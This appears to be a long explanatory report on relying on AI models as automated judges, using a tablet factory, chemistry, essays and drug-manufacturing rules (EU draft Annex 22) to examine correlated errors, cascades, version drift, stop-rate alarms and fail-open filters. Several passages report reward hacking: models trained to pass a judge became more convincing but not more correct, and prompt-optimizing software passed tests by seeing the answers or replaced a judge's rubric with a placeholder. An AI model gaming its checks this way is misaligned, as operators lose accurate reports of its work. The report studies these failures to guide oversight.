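Panels did correspondingly badly. On the chemistry answers, the three language models were right 77.8%, 76.1% and 79.2% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, their majority vote would have been right about 87% of the time, but it was right only 78.2% of the time. On the health replies, the same calculation gives 85%, but the majority vote was right 77.4% of the time. In both cases, the best of the three models did better alone. The three-model panel did not beat the most accurate single judge on any of the nine test sets, and adding JEV as a fourth member never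 produced a significant gain.

That comparison is a little unfair to panels, because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best judge using the same items they scored the panel on. An operator without labelled cases wouldn't know which judge to pick, and a panel protects against picking the worst. But no vote can correct an item that every judge gets wrong. JEV and the three language models all got the same 17 to 32% of items wrong in six of the graded test sets, and the same 64% in the essays.

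### Shared errors or bad labels

Some of these shared "errors" may not be errors. In the six graded test sets with several human raters per item, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors. Sometimes the judges even seem more likely to be right than the raters. For example, one criterion was whether a chatbot's reply used a supplied fact. For one reply, according to the record, there was no fact. Every judge answered that the reply hadn't used one, but all three raters had marked the criterion as met.

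Bad labels can't easily explain the results on health advice. Rao and Callison-Burch picked 12 of JEV's confident errors there, and the physicians who had labelled the replies were unanimous on 11 of them. The language models gave the same answer as JEV in 32 of 36 verdicts, when 10 would be expected if the errors were independent.

The judges may also have made the same errors on the essays because the criteria left out something the raters knew. The human labels put 36% of the essay scores in the top two of five levels, while JEV and the three language models put at most 4% there. The raters had training in marking learners' essays, but the judges had only short descriptions of each level, and the top one mentioned "native-like" facility. A judge that compares learners with native speakers will give low marks, and so will every other judge given the same description. Rao and Callison-Burch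 suggest this explanation but haven't tested it. It doesn't fit the Decider, which was given the same descriptions and, in one question format, matched the labels almost as often as the human raters did.

Judges bought from different companies may still have learned from some of the same sources. The Decider's published training code labels synthetic examples with GPT-5.6 Sol, which belongs to the same family as one of the three language models in the study. JEV's training data are secret, so outsiders cannot check for a similar connection.

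Two earlier studies suggest that the problem is general. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. According to Rao and Callison-Burch's summary, the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Better judges make fewer mistakes, but an operator can't expect a second good judge to catch the mistakes the first one still makes.

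Agreement among AI judges can also hide the fact that they all differ from human judgment in the same way, as may have happened with the three judges in the human-rights study by Raina and colleagues.

### When a second judge does help

These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose cascade from JEV to GPT-6 Astra kept GPT-6's accuracy at a lower cost. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated cascades. With the low-priced language models as second judges, the largest gain over the best single judge was 2.7 points, even when they chose the threshold on the test items, which inflates the gain. With the more expensive models, no cascade gained more than 1.7 points over the best judge in either price range.

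A second judge can improve on the first only where the first is wrong and the second is right. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong, so escalating to GPT-6 could correct most of JEV's errors. On the learners' essays, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right on only 9.4% of the scores that the Decider got wrong, so escalation could correct very few of them.

The type of task probably explains much of this difference. JEV's JudgeBench errors are mostly on logic, mathematics and code problems, which a model that reasons for longer can solve. But a judge can't work out how many grammar mistakes the raters allowed at level 3, however long it reasons. The choice of second judge may matter too, because Rao and Callison-Burch did not test a flagship model such as GPT-6.

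The studies also use different yardsticks. Li and colleagues compare their cascade with its own second judge, and a cascade beats that judge by

share of cases the first judge keeps × (first judge's accuracy on them − second judge's accuracy on them)

This figure can be high just because the second judge is weak. On a set of assistant replies, JEV decided 85.5% of the cases itself and passed the rest to DeepSeek V4 Pro. JEV was 7.6 points more accurate than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the cases it decided, so the cascade beat DeepSeek V4 Pro alone by 6.5 points. But Gemini 3.8 Flash alone was 1.4 points more accurate than the cascade.

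Compared with the best single judge, the cascade's gain in the Carnegie Mellon study almost disappears. On the study's 4,850 public items, a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 scored 90.2% and GPT-6 scored 90.0%, but GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 91.1%. A cascade that escalated to GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored 91.2%. The two studies therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. Both indicate that a cascade can save money without losing accuracy, but is only slightly more accurate than the best available judge.

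They also agree about confident errors, since GPT-6 shared nearly all the mistakes that JEV made with full confidence.

### Testing for shared errors

An operator can measure how much two judges' mistakes overlap before paying for the second judge. Suppose the factory has 400 batches known to be faulty, and each judge passes 20 of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second judge would pass about one of the 20 that the first passed. If it passes 10, half of the first judge's misses will get past both. With only 20 misses, the true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so the factory needs many known faults to measure the overlap precisely. It should repeat the test on sound batches, because judges that miss different faults may still raise the same false alarms.

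Rao and Callison-Burch recommend making this comparison on the same labelled cases used to set a cascade's threshold. The cases should resemble the live ones in difficulty as well as in kind. If a third of the batches are hard for any model and the rest are easy, the judges' errors will cluster on the hard third even if the judges have nothing else in common.

Panels are better suited to errors that vary between judges or runs. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 items, it gave the same verdict on only 71, and taking several votes can reduce that kind of inconsistency. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite a 2024 study, *Replacing Judges with Juries*, as evidence that panels of smaller models from different developers can reduce bias. But a panel costs more than a cascade because every judge has to evaluate every item.

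### A different kind of check

To catch errors that its AI judges share, the factory needs a check that fails for different reasons. Suppose it adds a laboratory test that misses 10% of faults, twice as many as its AI judge, but for unrelated reasons. Then 0.5% of faults would get past both. If it instead added a second AI judge that misses 5% of faults but shares half its errors with the first, 2.6% would get past both. The laboratory test is less accurate, but it would let through about a fifth as many faults because it catches more of those the first judge misses. It would also cause another wrong stop whenever it failed a sound batch that the AI judge had passed.

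A fixed rule can also serve as the second check. Ordinary code that compares a humidity reading with its limit won't misread the number, and a well-written report won't change its result. But if the sensor was faulty, the rule and the AI judge will both rely on the bad reading. An outside source doesn't necessarily help either. In the HALLMARK tests, access to bibliographic databases did not make GPT-5.1's flags more precise.

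The third option is a person, who can go to the warehouse and open a box. To check the verdict independently, that person needs evidence from outside the judge's record and should form a view before seeing the verdict. A second model should also form its view first. Li and colleagues did not show JEV's verdict to GPT-6, and they note that a second judge who sees the first one's verdict gains information but becomes more likely to repeat its errors.

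An operator should not count a second model as an independent review, whether it confirms a hold on a batch or decides a suspended user's appeal. An operator who logs that three models agreed should also log whether they read the same record and how often they had made the same mistakes on labelled cases.

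## When the judged adapt or the judge changes

The error rates in the earlier sections mostly come from test items whose authors had nothing to gain from the verdict. Once a verdict blocks a sale or suspends an account, the people it affects have a reason to find out what the judge rewards. The judge can also change when its provider replaces the model or someone edits the criteria, and the items it receives can change too. After any of these changes, a threshold that worked in testing may no longer work in use.

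### Buying a better score

Computer scientists call the first problem strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues describe it in *Strategic Classification* (2015) as a game between two players. The first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. The second, an applicant, sees the rule and can change the features it measures, at a cost. An applicant the rule would reject makes the change only if it costs less than acceptance is worth. The first player aims to classify applicants correctly as they were before the change.

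Their example is school admission. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose a school admits children from homes with at least 100 books, a place is worth €500 to every family, and a book costs €10. A family will buy up to 49 books to reach 100, so every family that starts with 51 or more gets in.

| Books at home | Families | Children who would do well | Admitted if nobody buys books | Admitted if families buy books |
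|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 300 | 240 | Yes | Yes |
| 51 to 99 | 300 | 120 | No | Yes |
| 50 or fewer | 400 | 80 | No | No |

If nobody buys books, the school admits 60 children who will struggle, and it judges 740 of the 1,000 children correctly. If families buy books, no child becomes a better student, but the school admits 240 who will struggle and judges 680 correctly.

The school can restore the original result by raising its threshold to 149. A family with 100 books will buy the other 49, but a family with 99 would have to spend the full €500, so it won't buy any. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves a general version of this for judges that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The best such judge raises its threshold by the most that an applicant can profitably add to the score.

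This remedy is unfair to families with 100 to 148 books, who now have to buy unread books to get a place they would have had anyway. It also assumes that a place is worth the same to everyone. A family that values it at €1,000 will buy up to 99 books, so it can get in if it starts with 50.

The school could instead keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable, because the rule may leak, outsiders can often work it out from past decisions, and the law sometimes requires disclosure. Real applicants understand rules less well than the applicants in the model do. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites field evidence that people sometimes work to change a feature in the wrong direction.

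Some applicants respond by improving. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) counts changing a feature as improvement if the feature causes the outcome, and as gaming if it merely accompanies the outcome. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), applicants improve when improving is easy, but when it is hard, everyone who responds games the judge instead. A tablet supplier can polish a surface more easily than it can strengthen a weak tablet, so a judge that looks at shine invites more gaming than one that uses breaking force.

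### Models trained to pass

The clearest recent measurements come from models trained on a judge's verdicts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had small Qwen3 models answer school math problems and judge their own answers without a reference, then trained them to prefer the answers that passed. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy did not widen.

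A panel of judges gave little protection. Zhou submitted the answers to three judges from different model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, because training against one judge had produced errors that also convinced the others.

The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, since only a wrong answer can pass by mistake. Zhou kept that share near 80% by making the models answer without reasoning first. When a model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The 74-point gap is therefore a poor predictor of the gap for a competent system, but it shows what can happen when most submissions are wrong.

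The same problem can arise without training, when software generates several answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Resubmitting revised work has a similar effect. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of faulty items, and its errors on different versions are independent, someone who submits ten faulty versions has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of getting at least one through. Operators should therefore track the number of attempts as well as the verdicts.

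In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports failures from several months of running software that rewrites prompts to raise their scores. One system passed all 47 contract-analysis cases because it had access to the answers. Without that access, it passed 68%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that Wahi's observations do not come from a controlled comparison.

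An early prototype of Wahi's software, meant to improve a judge of code quality, replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings, so the surrounding code filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. This happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the software kept the placeholder.

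### Keeping the evidence independent

People can also write submissions to influence a language-model judge. The operator's main protection against all these forms of gaming is to keep control of the evidence away from anyone who benefits from the verdict. In the tablet factory, the quality laboratory should choose which tablets to photograph, since the production team gains when a batch passes. Wahi applies the same principle to software. The component that proposes a change can't apply it, and fixed checks in ordinary code can overrule a judge's approval.

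The operator also needs to check a random sample using a method the applicants can't influence. In Zhou's experiment, the pass rate rose but the model's answers didn't improve. Only a comparison with the correct answers, which neither the model nor the judge had seen, revealed this.

When no correct answers are available, a judge can work out its own answer before it considers the submitted one. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the result and compare, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. This method works for problems the judge can solve, which included about 93% of the problems in this test. It doesn't help when there is nothing to solve, as with a photograph of a tablet.

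### A new version of the judge

Verdicts can change even without an announced upgrade, as JEV's did on seven JudgeBench pairs. Li and colleagues found that these changes nearly canceled out, moving its accuracy by only one item. An applicant would notice a changed verdict, but an operator who monitored only accuracy would hardly have noticed these changes. In a separate test, JEV repeated 99 of 100 verdicts after four days.

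New versions can have much larger effects. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had language models review submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using the official review form. The next table shows the share of ratings that favored acceptance in a sample of 24 papers, two of which Guo excluded for some models.

| Reviewer | Rated for acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
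| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share fell by 52 percentage points between the first and last of these versions. It fell by 53 points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60 papers. Rerunning the same version moved at most five papers across the threshold. Guo also told both Opus versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, but their shares still differed by 79 points on the sample of 24.

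The two versions agreed more on which papers were stronger than on how many to accept. On 57 other papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but the shares they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. A new version can therefore disrupt decisions based on a fixed threshold more than those based on a ranking.

A new version of a judge can be stricter without being worse. After Guo had the reviews rewritten in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model found support in the papers for 83% of the weaknesses listed by Opus 5.5 and 87% of those listed by Opus 4.6. The newer judge may simply find more weaknesses, but with a threshold set for the older one, it would still reject far more papers than the operator intended.

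Judges don't always become stricter either. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian exam-practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The panel included five pairs of older and newer models:

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
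| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Such shifts matter most at a pass mark. With the pass mark at 600, Nova Lite failed essays that should have passed according to their human scores, and these made up 56% of all the essays. Using 100 human-marked essays to adjust its scores cut this to 10%, but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%. Sunkavalli concludes that no judge on the panel is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

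An operator can ask for a fixed model version only for as long as the provider offers it. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

### Which repair fits

Adjusting the threshold is not always enough when the judge changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared successive versions of three open models on research proposals. If a new judge scores everything lower but keeps the same order, the operator can adjust the threshold. If it puts the items in a different order, no adjustment to the old scores will reproduce the new ones, and the operator has to score the items again. If it gives almost everything the same score, the operator shouldn't use it.

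Mistral Small 3.2 failed in this last way. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed from the previous version. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so anyone reading only the justifications could have missed the problem. Qwen 3.6 mostly became more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on known cases before a new judge decides anything important. They set the audit's limits after seeing some of their own data, although it gave the matching diagnosis on two later pairs of models. A newer judge may not be more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no robust gain in accuracy from one release to the next in the MiniMax M2 to M2.7 series.

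Edited criteria need the same audit. Guo removed one sentence stating that most submissions are rejected and that the models should neither inflate nor deflate scores. The share of submissions rated for acceptance rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. The operator should therefore treat a judge with edited criteria as a new judge and test it before its verdicts take effect. Change control in drug manufacturing has a similar requirement for changes to the process.

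### An alarm on the stop rate

Inputs can change while the model and its criteria stay the same. A new supplier's powder may make darker tablets, or a new lamp may cast shadows that look like chips. The easiest way to notice such a change is to count how often the judge stops the line.

The factory's judge normally stops 3.92% of batches. If the factory makes 100 batches a day and each has the same independent chance of a stop, the probability of 12 or more stops in a day is

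P(12 or more) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.0392^k × 0.9608^(100 − k), for k from 12 to 100

This comes to about 0.0006, so an alarm set at 12 would go off by chance less than once in 1,000 days. An alarm set at 11 would do so about once in 520 days. Both alarms would go off more often in practice because real batches are not fully independent. Those made from one bad drum of powder will fail together.

The daily alarm is slow to detect moderate changes. Suppose the new lamp lowers the judge's specificity from 97% to 94%, which doubles its wrong stops. The factory should then expect 6.89 stops a day, but would reach the alarm's threshold of 12 on only about 4% of days. Counting stops over ten days works better. An alarm set at 61 stops per 1,000 batches also has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of going off without a cause, and it would detect this change about 85% of the time.

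A count of stops is a very weak indicator of wrong passes. If the judge stopped catching faults, the expected number of stops would fall only from 3.92 to 2.97 a day. An alarm for days without stops wouldn't help, because even a healthy judge has such a day about once every 55 days. Successful gaming produces wrong passes, so an alarm based on stop counts will probably miss it.

### Whether the batches or the judge got worse

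Suppose that the ten-day alarm goes off and the factory finds that its stop rate has risen to 6.89%. Several causes would produce exactly this rate:

| What changed | Stops per 100 batches | Verdicts on stored known cases | Share of stops that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.92 | Same | 76% |
| Faulty batches rose from 1% to 4.2% | 6.89 | Same | 42% |
| A new version lowered specificity to 94% | 6.89 | Changed | 86% |
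| A new lamp lowered specificity to 94% | 6.89 | Same | 86% |

The alarm can't distinguish these causes, because the stop rate depends on both the share of faulty batches and the judge's error rates. Restoring the previous version of the judge would help with only one of them. If faulty batches are the cause, a manager who blames the judge and loosens its threshold will ship more faulty batches.

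A fixed set of known cases shows whether the judge has changed. The factory stores the records of some sound and faulty batches and regularly has the current judge evaluate them. Changes on the production line can't alter these records, so a lasting change in the verdicts points to the judge or its criteria. The set needs plenty of faulty batches because it may be the only quick warning that the judge has begun to miss them.

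The smaller the change the factory wants to detect, the more cases it needs. In Sunkavalli's data, re-scoring the same 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash that moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 human-labeled cases and one re-scored for every five new items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs, after a median of about 500 items. With 50 cases and one re-scored for every 20 new items, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs. On a second set of data, the 200-case setup detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs.

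In a harder test, Yitao Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which lowered its scores and could make the product look worse. The monitor correctly flagged the judge in 110 of 120 runs, some of which also included a real decline in the product. It had to wait before flagging the product so that evidence from the fixed cases could accumulate.

The test that triggers such an alarm has to account for repeated checking. Yitao Li also tried a common method that applies a 5% significance test after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

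To detect a problem with a new lamp, which stored photographs can't reveal, the factory can put a tray of reference tablets in front of the camera each morning. It can also test a random sample of 20 stopped batches, about three days' worth at the higher rate. Inspectors should find about 8 sound batches if the product got worse and about 17 if the judge's specificity fell. To find out whether a supplier has learned to get faulty batches through, inspectors have to test passed batches as well.

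## Limiting the stop, and the rules for drug batches

An operator who can't make a judge more accurate can still reduce the harm from its mistakes by making its stops reversible. If an alarm is based on ten days of stops, the judge rules on 1,000 batches before anyone investigates. With the new lamp, it would wrongly stop about 59 of them. A manager can release those batches once the mistake is found if the warehouse only held them, but if a machine destroyed them, the factory has to make them again.

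### How far a stop can be undone

| Action | What happens to the batch | How to reverse a wrong stop | What the factory loses anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | It moves on with a note attached | Delete the note | A few minutes of someone's attention |
| Hold | It stays where it is | Release it | Time and shelf life |
| Divert | It goes to a reject area or a reprocessing line | Retrieve it, if it is still identifiable and unchanged | Time, handling and sometimes the product |
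| Discard | The factory destroys it | Make another | The batch, and the evidence about the verdict |

A stop can become harder to reverse over time. A hold becomes a discard when the tablets expire, and a diverted batch can't be recovered once someone mixes it with others. Letting a batch pass also belongs on the scale, near the irreversible end, because a company can recall a shipment but not the tablets patients have already taken. Holding a doubtful batch therefore means choosing a reversible action over an irreversible one. The choice is harder when the stop can't be undone either, as when a filter blocks an urgent message.

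Suppose that holding a batch costs €2,000 in testing and delay, and that the test reliably shows whether the batch is faulty. Destroying a sound batch costs €20,000, the earlier figure for a wrong stop. The factory's judge stops 392 of 10,000 batches, of which 297 are sound. Discarding all 392 would waste €5.94 million of good product, while holding and testing them would cost €784,000. If p is again the probability that the batch is faulty, discarding it untested is cheaper only when

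(1 − p) × 20,000 < 2,000

which means p must be above 90%. Only 24% of this judge's stops are right. To reach 90% with the same sensitivity and the same share of faulty batches, it would need a specificity of about 99.9%. By the rule of three, the factory could claim that figure only after the judge had evaluated about 2,800 sound batches without a single wrong stop.

An AI judge whose accuracy hasn't been established may therefore hold batches but shouldn't destroy them. Each test on a held batch shows whether the judge was right, and the factory can use these results to decide whether the judge is accurate enough to take stronger action.

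Rejecting a single tablet at once, by contrast, makes sense because the loss from a wrong rejection is tiny. Kim and Han's press wrongly rejects 2.4% of sound tablets, and nobody could check one of those verdicts directly without breaking the tablet.

### When the judge gives no usable answer

A judge can time out, crash or return text that the software can't read as a verdict. The system fails open if it then lets everything through, and fails closed if it stops everything.

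LiteLLM's filter fails open. If the call to the judge fails or the verdict is unreadable, the filter logs a warning, records that it got no response, and returns the answer to the user. None of the filter's listed settings changes this. LiteLLM also disables retries and the usual fallback models for the judge call, so that no other model can replace the one the operator chose. A single failed call therefore lets an answer through unjudged. If calls failed independently 1% of the time, one retry would cut the chance of this from 1% to 0.01%.

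Failing open is reasonable for an ordinary chatbot, because otherwise an outage at the judge's provider would take down the whole service. Even then, LiteLLM warns that repeated judge failures can trigger a temporary pause on a model deployment the judge shares with user traffic.

The tablet factory should fail closed, meaning that it does not ship unchecked batches when its judge is down. If the judge is down for a day, 100 batches are left waiting for a verdict, and on average one is faulty. Shipping them all would cost an expected €1 million. Holding them until the judge is back would delay them by a day, and testing them all by hand would cost €200,000.

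Anyone who can make the judge fail, for example with text that triggers its safety filter, can get past a system that fails open. With a system that fails closed, the same trick can halt production or block other people's messages. Before falling back on either default, an operator can retry the judge and then use a simpler check, such as fixed rules.

A meaningless score in a valid format is harder to catch than a crash. The default ratings in Wahi's software and the nearly uniform scores from Mistral Small 3.2 were all readable numbers. Operators should never use a default score in place of a missing verdict, and they should treat a long run of identical scores as a possible failure.

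### False trips and failures to trip

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants have dealt with the same two errors for decades. A false trip shuts the plant down when nothing is wrong, and a failure to trip leaves it running when it should stop. Engineers count false trips per year, but failures to trip as a share of demands, the times when the plant needed to be shut down.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, limits how often a shutdown may fail when it is needed. The limit is fewer than one in ten demands at the lowest safety level and fewer than one in a hundred at the next. By these limits alone, the factory's judge, which misses 5% of faulty batches, would reach the lowest level, and Kim and Han's press, which misses 18% of faulty tablets, would not. But the limits apply to shutdowns that a plant needs no more than once a year, and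 the standard also sets requirements for how engineers develop the software.

How often a safeguard's failures cause harm depends heavily on how often the safeguard is needed. If a plant needs its shutdown once a year and the shutdown fails 5% of the time, the plant can expect an accident about every 20 years. The factory makes about one faulty batch a day, so a judge that misses 5% of faulty batches will pass one about every 20 days. Halving the number of faulty batches would prevent as many wrong passes as halving the judge's miss rate.

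Safety engineers also worry about a shutdown that has broken without anyone noticing, because it may look healthy until the day the plant needs it. They test it at fixed intervals, and the time between tests determines how long a hidden failure lasts:

share of time out of action ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

Suppose the judge stops catching faults, without producing an error message, once every 1,000 days on average. If the factory runs its stored faulty cases through the judge every 30 days, a failure lasts 15 days on average, so the judge is out of action 1.5% of the time. About 15 faulty batches would ship during each failure. Daily testing would reduce the time out of action to 0.05%. Testing helps only with failures that the stored cases can reveal, which excludes a bad lamp.

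False trips can become a safety problem too. Restarting a chemical plant has its own hazards, and staff who have seen many false trips may be tempted to disable the shutdown. The factory's judge makes about three wrong stops a day, so its managers would soon be tempted to do the same.

### Overrides, deadlines and suspension

A person must be able to release a batch that the judge held, or hold one that it passed. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui et al., 2025) calls for access controls that let only qualified people override a model, and for a log of every override. Chemical plants add a further safeguard by having a named person authorize any bypass of a shutdown, for a stated reason and a limited time.

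The log should contain enough to reconstruct the decision, including the record the judge evaluated, the model version, the criteria, the score, the threshold and the action. For an override, it should also contain evidence specific enough to help the next reviewer, such as "twenty tablets tested, all within limits" rather than "released after review".

Every hold needs a deadline, especially when a backlog is growing. The factory's judge normally holds 3.92 batches a day, so a laboratory that can test five a day will keep up. With the new lamp, the judge holds 6.89 a day, and the backlog grows by about 19 batches in ten days.

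What should happen at the deadline depends on who bears the harm. When a hold on a drug batch reaches its deadline, the case should go to someone more senior. If the hold expired automatically, a faulty batch could ship just because nobody had time to test it. An account suspension mostly harms the account holder, so in most cases it should lapse unless a reviewer confirms it. This also gives the platform a reason to review cases on time.

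The operator should also decide in advance which events will stop the judge from acting without review. Good triggers include a changed verdict on stored cases with known answers, an untested model version, an alarm on the stop rate, a rise in failed calls and a backlog that the reviewers can't clear. A trigger doesn't prove the judge is at fault, but the operator can quickly restore automatic decisions if the judge turns out to be sound.

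Cases still have to be decided while the AI judge is suspended. Switching LiteLLM's filter from blocking to logging lets everything through, and the equivalent switch in the factory would mean shipping every batch unchecked. People or the previous inspection method would have to take over, and if neither were available, the batches would have to wait.

Some operators could also cap the number of automatic stops. A platform might let its judge suspend up to twice the usual daily number of accounts and require a person to confirm any beyond that. A cap is riskier for the factory, because one bad drum of powder can spoil many batches. The judge would then reach its cap on a day when most of its stops were right.

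### Draft rules for drug factories

European regulators have proposed written rules on many of these points for drug factories. *Annex 22*, released for consultation in July 2025, is a draft addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of authorities that inspect drug factories, worked on its draft with inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

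The draft covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A judge that decides which batches ship would clearly count. The model must be static, so it can't learn from new data while in use, and deterministic, so identical inputs always produce identical outputs. A trained random forest like the one in Kim and Han's press can meet both conditions.

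Repeatability keeps a test useful, though it doesn't make a judge accurate. If an unchanged system always gives the same record the same verdict, an inspector can rerun an old case after a complaint, and a different verdict shows that something in the system has changed.

**Describing the use.** Before testing starts, an expert in the process must approve a description of the model's task and of the data it will receive, including rare variations. Where relevant, the factory divides the data into subgroups, for example by site, equipment, material or type of defect.

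A case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* illustrates the need to check accuracy by subgroup. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, meaning departures from procedure. The tool was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the client also used it at a packaging site. There it did not find words from its training, such as "sterile", and rated every deviation low or medium, although some should have been high. The quality team approved each rating because it looked plausible. The error came to light only when someone compared several months of ratings by site. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but overall accuracy could easily hide such an error.

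The model's acceptance criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organizations have never measured the error rate of the people a model would replace. They would have to measure it before they could show that the model is no worse.

Published claims about automated inspection don't fill this gap. Romero-Obon and colleagues report that deep-learning systems outperform older rule-based cameras at finding particles, cracks and wrong fill volumes in injectable drugs. But they give no miss rates or false-reject rates, and a comparison with older cameras is of little use to a factory where people do the inspecting. Kim and Han do give error rates, but for a press that relies on force readings rather than images. Since they tested it on only 111 faulty tablets, its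 true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 88%. If the existing inspection caught 80% of faults, this test couldn't show whether the press was better or worse.

A model might also catch more faults than the inspectors while rejecting more sound tablets. The draft lists sensitivity and specificity among the suitable measures but doesn't explain how to weigh a gain in one against a loss in the other. The cost formula for thresholds could provide that weighting.

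**Testing on independent data.** The test data must cover every subgroup and be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. Suppose there are five types of fault, and the factory wants to show with 95% confidence that its judge misses fewer than 5% of each type. The factory needs about 60 faulty cases of each type, or 300 in all, and the judge must catch every one.

Several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests can verify the labels on the test data. Nobody may use the test data to develop the model, and the factory must control access to the data and record how often it uses them. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the model. If a company is too small to separate these roles, someone who has seen the data may work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

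The draft advises against generating test data, for example with generative AI. It isn't clear whether this advice also covers real tablets that technicians damage on purpose. Damaging tablets may be the only practical way to collect enough examples of rare faults.

**Recording reasons.** During testing, the system must record which features of the input contributed to a decision such as a rejection. The draft suggests heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the decision, and two statistical methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributed to a verdict, and LIME fits a simple model to the judge's behavior around a single case. An expert who reviews a heat map might find that the judge is reacting to a shadow rather than a chipped edge. The requirement applies only to testing, so it doesn't guarantee a recorded reason for each rejection once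 the judge is in use.

**Leaving cases undecided.** The factory must log the model's confidence in each test verdict and set a suitable threshold. If confidence is very low, the factory should consider having the model return "undecided". The draft doesn't specify what happens to an undecided batch. If a factory shipped these batches by default, the safeguard would cause wrong passes.

**Controlling changes.** The factory must assess whether any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process calls for retesting, and must justify a decision not to retest. This includes changes to the physical objects the model examines, so a new tablet coating would count. After deployment, the factory must monitor the model's performance and whether its inputs still match the approved description. The draft gives a change in lighting as an example of something to watch for.

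Where the model only advises a human operator, the factory may test it less thoroughly. In return, the factory must describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual task, and keep records. In a critical process, the operator may have to review every output. Bhandari calls this a trade and thinks the operator's side is harder to manage, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

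### Whether to exclude language models

The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses, even when a person reviews their verdicts. In non-critical uses, qualified staff must always be responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable. An automatic hold that nobody reviews would be hard to reconcile with this rule, even for a minor task.

Repeatability is a weak reason for the exclusion on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol never changed its verdict when Li and colleagues repeated a request, and a judge that varies slightly could still make fewer errors than one that never varies. Drapeau notes that drug makers already validate biological tests whose results vary. The deeper problem, in his view, is that several of the draft's other controls are difficult to apply to a language model:

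- The factory can't inspect the training data, so it can't show that the test cases weren't among them.
- A model's explanation of its verdict is more generated text, which may not reflect how it reached the verdict.
- The probability a model assigns to its words doesn't measure whether they are true.
- The provider can change a hosted model without the factory knowing.

The first objection is weaker for a factory than for most users, because the draft lets a company collect its test data after training has ended. Photographs of batches made after the model's release can't have been in its training data, though similar ones might have been. A factory can deal with the third objection by checking the judge's confidence against labelled cases, as it should for any judge. Running a downloadable model on its own computers would largely solve the fourth.

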